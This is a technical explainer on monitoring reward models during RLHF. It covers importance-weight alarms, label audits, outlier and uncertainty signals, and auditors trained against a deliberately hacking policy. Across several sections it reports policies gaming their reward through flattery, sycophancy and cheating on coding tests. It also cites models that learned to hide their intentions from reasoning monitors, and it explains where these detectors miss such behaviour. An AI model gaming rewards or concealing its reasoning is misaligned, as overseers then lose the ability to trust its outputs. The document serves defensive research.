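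For training, Xu and colleagues restricted the weights much more tightly, to between 0.04 and 2.5. In the flattery example, this limit cuts the correction from a flattering–plain pair by more than three-quarters. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the resulting policies beat both PPO and DPO by wide margins on Reddit summaries. On a dialogue dataset, the version with a Bradley–Terry reward model beat PPO 57% of the time and roughly tied with DPO, while a version with a more general preference model did best. PPO's policy tended to collapse into repeating high-scoring tokens on that dataset when the reward model had overfitted. The new method also differs from PPO in its objective and its KL estimate, so these win rates don't isolate the effect of the correction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the correction's variance may remain a problem when the policies are far apart.

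Several related methods try to make preference training more robust. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reduce the variance of the reward and policy estimates when the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Phuc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies importance weights to methods like DPO, whose policies can also deteriorate during training. *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses importance weights in DPO to account for differences between the training data and the conditions of use.

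### Adapting to new outputs without weights

A reward model can also learn from the current policy's unlabelled responses, which avoids the density ratio. One method, Reward Learning on Policy, invents labels for them. It samples ten replies to a prompt, groups those that mean the same thing, and, if the largest group is big enough, labels one of its replies as better than a reply from another group. Ackermann and colleagues tested their own implementation of this method. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it won 57.1% of comparisons, less than PPO's 62.9%, and results varied a great deal between seeds. On chat, it did slightly better than PPO with Pythia and worse with Qwen. Because the labels favour the most common answer, the reward model learns to prefer a flattering claim if most of the policy's replies repeat it.

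Wu and Choudhury adapt the reward model with DIAL, the embedding method they also used to transfer preferences between languages. After each pass of PPO through the prompts, the policy generates one new response to every prompt. The reward model then trains on the old comparisons while a second objective makes its embeddings of old and new responses hard to tell apart.

The experiment used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 227 questions that a chatbot should either answer or refuse, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Over three seeds, the share of correct decisions rose faster with the updated reward model than with a fixed one, and ended higher on held-out questions. But the fixed reward model received no further training, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of matching the embeddings from that of extra training on the old labels.

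Wu and Choudhury warn that the reward model can match the embeddings through a shortcut. Suppose it has learned to pick the vegetable out of a list of fruit, and the new task is to pick the fruit out of a list of vegetables. It can match fruit with fruit and vegetables with vegetables, keep its rule of picking whatever isn't fruit, and so choose wrongly every time.

Matching the embeddings too well would also make the scores useless for monitoring. The reward model computes its score from the embedding, so if old and new responses had the same distribution of embeddings, their average scores would be equal. In the three-type example, the current policy would score 0.59, the same as the labelled policy, whether its gold reward had risen or fallen.

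## How early could a warning come, and what do other signals offer?

A useful alarm goes off before the gold reward falls and doesn't go off in runs where the gold reward keeps rising. An alarm based on importance weights often meets the first condition but can't meet the second, because it measures only how far the policy has moved. Fresh judgments of the policy's outputs measure the reward model's error directly, and a modest number is enough. Some signals inside the reward model and the policy need no new labels, but their value as warnings is much less certain.

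### The weight alarm on a training timeline

In the normal token model, the ESS fraction is $e^{-2K}$ at a KL divergence of $K$ nats, so an alarm set to go off when the fraction falls to 5% would do so at $K = \tfrac12\ln 20$, or about 1.5 nats. Other kinds of weights give somewhat different figures, but all are well below the roughly 10 nats at which OpenAI saw the true reward begin to decline.

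| Event | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| ESS of preference pairs reaches 5%, normal model | 0.75 |
| ESS of single responses reaches 5%, normal model | 1.5 |
| ESS reaches 5% under best-of-n sampling ($n \approx 40$) | 2.7 |
| Latest point at which ESS can reach 5%, for any policy | 3.0 |
| True reward typically begins to fall in OpenAI's reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization | about 10 |

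Because KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no penalty, a run that peaks at 10 nats reaches 1.5 nats after $\sqrt{0.15}$, or 39%, of the steps to the peak. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning shows how much of the improvement has happened by then. If $K^\star$ is the divergence at the peak and $c = \sqrt{K/K^\star}$, their formula becomes

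$$\frac{R(K)}{R(K^\star)} = c\,(1-\ln c).$$

At 1.5 nats this gives 75% of the peak gain, so stopping at the alarm would give up about a quarter. Gao and colleagues say their formula probably doesn't hold near the start of training, so the figure is rough.

The alarm would come early in that run, but not unreasonably early. However, its threshold would be 1.5 nats in every other run too. The frozen-sampler runs, which drifted by about 0.7 nats per step, would have set it off at the third step. In the legal-reasoning run whose accuracy collapsed, it would have gone off during the decline if the logged KL was an average per token. If the log covered whole responses, ESS stayed above 98% and the alarm would never have gone off. The turning point also depends on the reward model. In the earlier example of right and wrong answers with normally distributed scores, two reward models with nearly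 the same benchmark accuracy had turning points at 1.1 and 7 nats.

The same curve suggests that a late alarm does less harm than it might seem to. At twice the peak divergence, the policy keeps 92% of the peak gain, and at four times it keeps 61%. The gain disappears only at $e^2$, or 7.4, times the peak divergence. Best-of-n loses its gain faster. Its curve becomes $c(2-c)$, which leaves 83% at twice the peak divergence and nothing at four times. Developers who save checkpoints can go back to a better one, so if they haven't released the model, a late alarm mostly wastes computing time.

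A pilot experiment might give a better warning than a universal threshold. With the reward model held fixed, Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. Developers could therefore use a small policy and a stand-in gold model to estimate the KL divergence at which a larger policy's gold reward will peak. The accuracy of this forecast depends on how closely the stand-in matches human judgment.

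### What fresh labels cost

The direct alternative is to have people judge a random sample of the current policy's outputs, as in the transport audit, which caught a deliberately unhelpful policy. Let $\delta$ be the average reward model error that developers want to detect, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the errors on individual responses. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real error of that size, the number of labels is

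$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 7.85\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If $\sigma = 0.3$, detecting an average error of 0.1 takes 71 labels, and an error of 0.05 takes 283. Testing only for overrating reduces these numbers to 56 and 223. Noisier judgments require more labels. For example, yes-or-no verdicts can have a standard deviation of 0.5, which raises the 71 labels to 197.

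These fresh-label counts stay the same however far the policy has moved, while the number of old labels needed grows with the drift. At the three-type example's ESS fraction of 0.19, matching 71 fresh labels takes roughly 380 old ones. In the example itself, where all the error falls on the most heavily weighted type, it would take about 1,350. On long text, the number soon becomes impractical. In the normal model, matching the same 71 fresh labels takes 1,400 old labels at 1.5 nats of drift, 1.6 million at 5 nats and 34 billion at 10 nats.

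An audit can also give a warning before the gold reward falls, because overrating starts earlier than the decline. Suppose the score under best-of-n rises linearly, as $\alpha d$, while the gold reward follows $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d = \sqrt{K}$ and $K$ is the KL divergence. The average overrating, which is the score minus the gold reward, is then $\beta d^2$. It grows in proportion to the KL divergence and equals the peak gain in gold reward when that peak is reached. If the peak gain is 0.3, the overrating reaches 0.1 at a third of the KL divergence at the peak, when the gold reward has made 82% of its gain. Gao and colleagues found that a straight line did not fit the scores well, so these fractions are only illustrative.

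Detecting the fall itself is harder because it requires comparing two checkpoints. With separate samples, detecting a change of 0.1 in the average error takes 142 labels per checkpoint. Using the same prompts for both would reduce that number if the two checkpoints' errors on a given prompt tend to be similar.

### Testing at many checkpoints

A 5% false alarm rate applies to one test. If developers audit 20 checkpoints of a run in which the reward model stays accurate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the tests, giving each a significance level of 0.25%. This raises the number of labels needed to detect an error of 0.1 from 71 to 135 per checkpoint, or 2,700 for the run.

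Another method allows a test after every label. Developers start with an imaginary capital of 1 and multiply it after each label by $1-\lambda e_i$, where $e_i$ is the reward model error, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $\lambda$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Overrated responses have negative errors, which increase the capital. If the reward model doesn't overrate responses on average, the expected capital never grows. Under an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, so an alarm at 20 has a false alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole run, however often developers check.

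Suppose errors of −0.4 and 0.2 are equally common, so the average error is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 80 labels, close to the number a single ordinary test needs.

This method has a weakness: the capital shrinks while the reward model is accurate. After 500 labels with errors of 0.3 in either direction, it would typically have fallen by a factor of about 300, and a later breakdown would take about 150 extra labels to detect. Developers can avoid this by splitting the capital into 20 equal parts and starting to bet one more part at each checkpoint. Each part has to grow 400-fold to reach 20, which takes about 160 labels, but the reward model's earlier accuracy no longer delays the alarm.

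### Errors too rare to move the average

Suppose the reward model overrates 1% of responses by a full point and is right on average about the rest. The average error is then only −0.01, and detecting it would take about 7,800 labels with the same noise as before. An audit of 71 responses would have a 49% chance of containing no severe errors. Finding none would rule out only rates above about 4%, with 95% confidence.

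Auditors should therefore count severe errors separately instead of relying on the average. If one response in 100 has a severe error, it takes 299 random labels to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Optimization favours errors that raise the score, so finding them takes fewer labels when auditors sample the highest-scoring responses. If all the severe errors are in the top tenth by score, one in ten responses there has one, and 29 labels are enough for the same 95% chance. Developers can also include these extra labels in the average if they use the Horvitz–Thompson method again, weighting each response by the inverse of its chance of being chosen. The weights stay small because the developers now choose the sampling probabilities.

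Signals that need no labels could also warn that the reward model is breaking down. Even a signal too unreliable to justify stopping a run can point to outputs that people should judge.

### Outliers in a compressed representation

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* introduces InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. The training objective favors vectors that predict preferences and penalizes any other information they keep about the response. The aim is to discard harmless differences, such as changes in wording, that make token-level weights collapse.

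The detector compares new vectors with those of the starting policy's responses, which have mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a vector $s$ is

$$D^2 = (s-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-m),$$

which measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations between dimensions. If the starting vectors are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution. With 128 dimensions its average is 128, and 1% of responses exceed about 168. The detector counts a response as an outlier if it passes that cut-off, and the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of outliers among the current policy's responses.

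In training runs with four language models, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply when the policy was optimized against a standard reward model. It rose at the same time as responses that GPT-4 classified as reward hacking began to appear. On the two datasets tested with Llama 2 7B, using MOP to stop training early also produced a better policy than either continuing or using a KL penalty. Of these signals, MOP is the closest to a tested alarm. However, the study doesn't measure how long before the decline MOP rises, or how often it rises in runs without hacking.

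Some evidence suggests that MOP stays low when a policy changes harmlessly. Policies trained against InfoRM itself improved, and their MOP remained low. MOP was also low with a second version of the method, but that is much weaker evidence because training directly penalized the Mahalanobis distance.

Developers should measure the false alarm rate on fresh responses from the starting policy rather than assume the nominal 1%. To make the starting vectors look more normal, the method keeps only those inside a high-probability region. The covariance then describes a narrower group than the starting policy produces, so more than 1% of ordinary responses may count as outliers.

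MOP can also miss a change confined to one feature. Suppose flattery shifts one dimension by three standard deviations and leaves the other 127 unchanged. This raises the average $D^2$ from 128 to 137, and only about 4% of flattering responses would exceed the cut-off. If half the outputs were flattering, MOP would rise from 1% to about 2.6%. Several thousand responses would be enough to detect that rise, but only if harmless drift didn't cause similar ones. GPT-4's definition of hacking covered repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant content, so the tests didn't cover fluent, flattering answers.

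The method requires a special reward model, InfoRM, because outliers in a standard reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Developers could still train against a standard reward model and use InfoRM only for monitoring, as in the experiments.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of reward models fitted to the same labels from different random starting points. The models should agree where labels are plentiful but extrapolate differently where they are scarce, so the spread of their scores indicates uncertainty. Since 2023, researchers have mainly used this spread to penalize responses with uncertain scores during training.

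Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed a cheaper measure that needs only one reward model. A reward model's last layer turns an internal vector $v$ into a score. With $v_i$ for the vectors of the labelled responses and a small constant $\lambda$, the uncertainty is proportional to

$$U = \sqrt{v^\top M^{-1} v}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i v_i v_i^\top.$$

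$U$ is small if many labelled responses have vectors pointing in a similar direction. If each type in the three-type example has its own direction and $\lambda = 1$, $U$ is $1/\sqrt{1+m}$ for a type with $m$ labels. With 12 plain, 7 detailed and 1 flattering label, $U$ is 0.28, 0.35 and 0.71 respectively. Its average rises from 0.33 under the labelled policy to 0.52 under the current one. It would rise by the same amount if the third type were excellent instead of flattering. Like ESS, $U$ measures coverage, though in a space that may be more relevant to the score.

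Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches using policies and reward models with 7 billion parameters and a gold model with 13 billion. They trained the policies with PPO for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty and recorded outputs every ten steps. The table shows the correlation between average uncertainty and the gap between the score and the gold reward.

| Uncertainty measure | Dialogue | Summaries |
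|---|---|---|
| Last layer of one 7B model | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Ensemble of three 7B models | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 0.79 | −0.59 |

The last row shows that agreement within a small ensemble can be misleading. On summaries, the three smaller models tended to agree more as the score became less trustworthy, and using five of them didn't fix this.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the gap and the uncertainty both grew during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily over a run correlate strongly. The training step number might have correlated with the gap nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues didn't set an alarm threshold, so their results don't include a false alarm rate. They used the uncertainty mainly in a new training method, AdvPO, which optimizes the policy against the most pessimistic scores that the uncertainty allows. In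 the gold-model test, AdvPO reduced overoptimization and the uncertainty stayed stable. Those runs can't show how an alarm would behave in ordinary harmless training, because AdvPO itself holds the uncertainty down.

Later results point to a more basic limit, which is that models fitted to the same labels also learn the same mistakes. If annotators favoured flattery, every member of an ensemble will confidently overrate it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user who disagrees with a correct answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, PPO raised the rate from 34% to 68%, while training against an averaged ensemble raised it to 50%, so the ensemble prevented about half of the increase. The test measured the effect of averaging the members' scores rather than the value of their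 disagreement as a warning, but shared errors weaken both methods.

### Auditors trained on deliberate hacking

Beigi and colleagues trained a detector on examples of hacking generated for that purpose. They used PPO to train one language model, the hacker, to earn high scores from a frozen reward model while avoiding detection. They trained a small network, the auditor, to distinguish the hacker's exploits from responses that people preferred, using the reward model's internal vector for each response.

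Only some of the hacker's high-scoring responses are exploits, so a response becomes a training example only if it outscores the one people preferred and passes a second test. The direction from the rejected response's vector to the hacker's must differ from the direction from the rejected response's vector to the preferred one's. The hacker and auditor take turns improving, and a store of past exploits keeps the auditor from forgetting old ones.

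The auditor could distinguish exploits from genuine responses that the reward model scored about equally. On 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits with similarly high scores, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits. The auditor's average probability that a response was genuine was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. Across sycophancy, excessive length and cheating on coding tests, the auditor had a false positive rate of 4.4% to 6.8% and missed 5.2% to 8.6% of exploits.

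Those error rates probably overstate the auditor's accuracy. They imply an AUC (the chance that the auditor ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit) of at least 0.85 in each area, but the average AUC in another of the paper's tests was 0.82. The two tests must have used different samples, and the second sample was presumably harder. The auditor's performance also depends on which exploits the hacker found. An auditor trained on sycophancy detected length exploits, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from coding gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

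Even with the better error rates, the auditor would be a poor alarm for single responses. If 1% of outputs are sycophantic exploits, it flags 7.6% of all outputs, and only about one in eight of those is an exploit. The overall share of flagged outputs is more useful. It would be 6.8% for a policy with no exploits, and a sample of about 7,000 unlabelled outputs could distinguish that from 7.6%. This works only if the false positive rate stays constant as the policy changes, and a harmless change of style could easily raise that rate by a percentage point.

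Beigi and colleagues used the auditor to reduce the reward of suspicious responses during training, which brought the sycophancy rate down to 36%, but they didn't test it as an advance warning. Their curves show that the available warning time varies. With sycophancy, the score and true performance rose together for a long time before diverging. With coding, performance collapsed abruptly soon after the model discovered how to cheat, so infrequent checks could miss the start of the collapse.

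### Hidden states and perturbation tests

The policy's internal activity offers another signal. Wang and colleagues' survey describes a method that tracks the size of the hidden states in the policy's final layer. The method's developers found that this size drops sharply, compared with the starting policy, as reward hacking sets in. They attribute the drop to the policy ignoring the prompt and reusing a template that scores well. The measurement takes almost no extra computation, but it might miss a hack tailored to each prompt, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes.

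*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses hidden states to repair the reward model. The method feeds the policy's last-layer states into the scoring layer and retrains a small part of the reward model at every step. This raised win rates by 5 to 8 percentage points on a chat benchmark and by 6 on summaries. However, the method doesn't check the scores independently. The highest-scoring response in each group becomes the winner in the new training pairs, so if the reward model already scores flattery highest, the update reinforces that mistake.

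Perturbation tests change a response and check whether its score changes as it should. Wang and colleagues describe a version called evaluator stress tests, which compares the effects of changing a response's format and damaging its content. If a checkpoint's higher scores disappear when the format changes but remain when the content gets worse, the policy is probably exploiting the format. Unlike a distance measure, the test examines what the reward model responds to, but it can find only the kinds of exploit that someone has written a perturbation for.

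*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports error rates for six detectors run on games and simulated control tasks. Checked against 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, the detectors found 81.7% of the hacked episodes, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. But two of the six compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which a game can supply at every step but developers using RLHF don't have.

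### A monitor that changes method as the policy drifts

Weights are most useful early, while the policies are close, and audits become worth the effort later. A monitor for a run that might reach 20 nats could combine the two as follows. The thresholds are starting points based on the normal model and an error standard deviation of 0.3, and nobody has tested the combination.

1. **Before training**, developers set aside 1,500 individually rated responses from the labelled policy and never use them to fit the reward model or choose checkpoints. They also keep the labelled policy, so that one program can compute both sets of token probabilities. If they plan to use MOP, last-layer uncertainty or a trained auditor, they measure its false alarm rate on a few short runs that audits have shown to be harmless.

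2. **Up to 1.5 nats**, they estimate the doubly robust correction from the reserved labels at each checkpoint. At an ESS fraction of 5%, 1,500 old labels are worth about 75 fresh ones, just enough to detect an average error of 0.1. They also record the raw mean weight and the share of current outputs with weights above 15,000, ten times the number of labels. If that share passes 5%, they begin audits at once.

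3. **After 1.5 nats**, they hold ten audits at equal intervals of training steps. Each uses 106 random outputs, enough to detect overrating of 0.1 with a 5% false alarm rate across all ten. A further 29 outputs from the top tenth by score check for rare, severe errors. The whole schedule takes 1,350 judgments. A sudden rise in one of the label-free signals brings the next audit forward, and some of the extra judgments go to the outputs it flagged.

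4. **Between audits**, importance weights become useful again, because each audit supplies labels from a recent policy. If the policy moves in a steady direction, so that KL grows with the square of the steps, neighbouring audits are only about 0.13 nats apart. Labels from the previous audit would then keep about three-quarters of their value, and those from the one before about a third. Pooling them would roughly double the effective number of labels. If the policy changes direction often, the old audits lose value faster, and ESS computed from the current policy's own outputs should show this.

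Developers should keep these signals out of the training reward. Wang and colleagues warn that optimization will make any measure in the training loop less reliable, and they cite models that learned to hide their intentions when training penalized what they wrote in their reasoning. Using an audit to choose checkpoints applies much weaker pressure, but developers still need to evaluate the final checkpoint with a set of judgments that played no part in the choice.

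If an audit finds overrating of 0.1, developers should audit more often, since overrating of that size doesn't mean that the policy has become worse. If the average score plus the audited error falls clearly below its earlier best, they should return to the best checkpoint and collect new comparisons there. After they refit the reward model to those comparisons, that checkpoint becomes the labelled policy, all the weights return to 1, and the monitor restarts from its first step.
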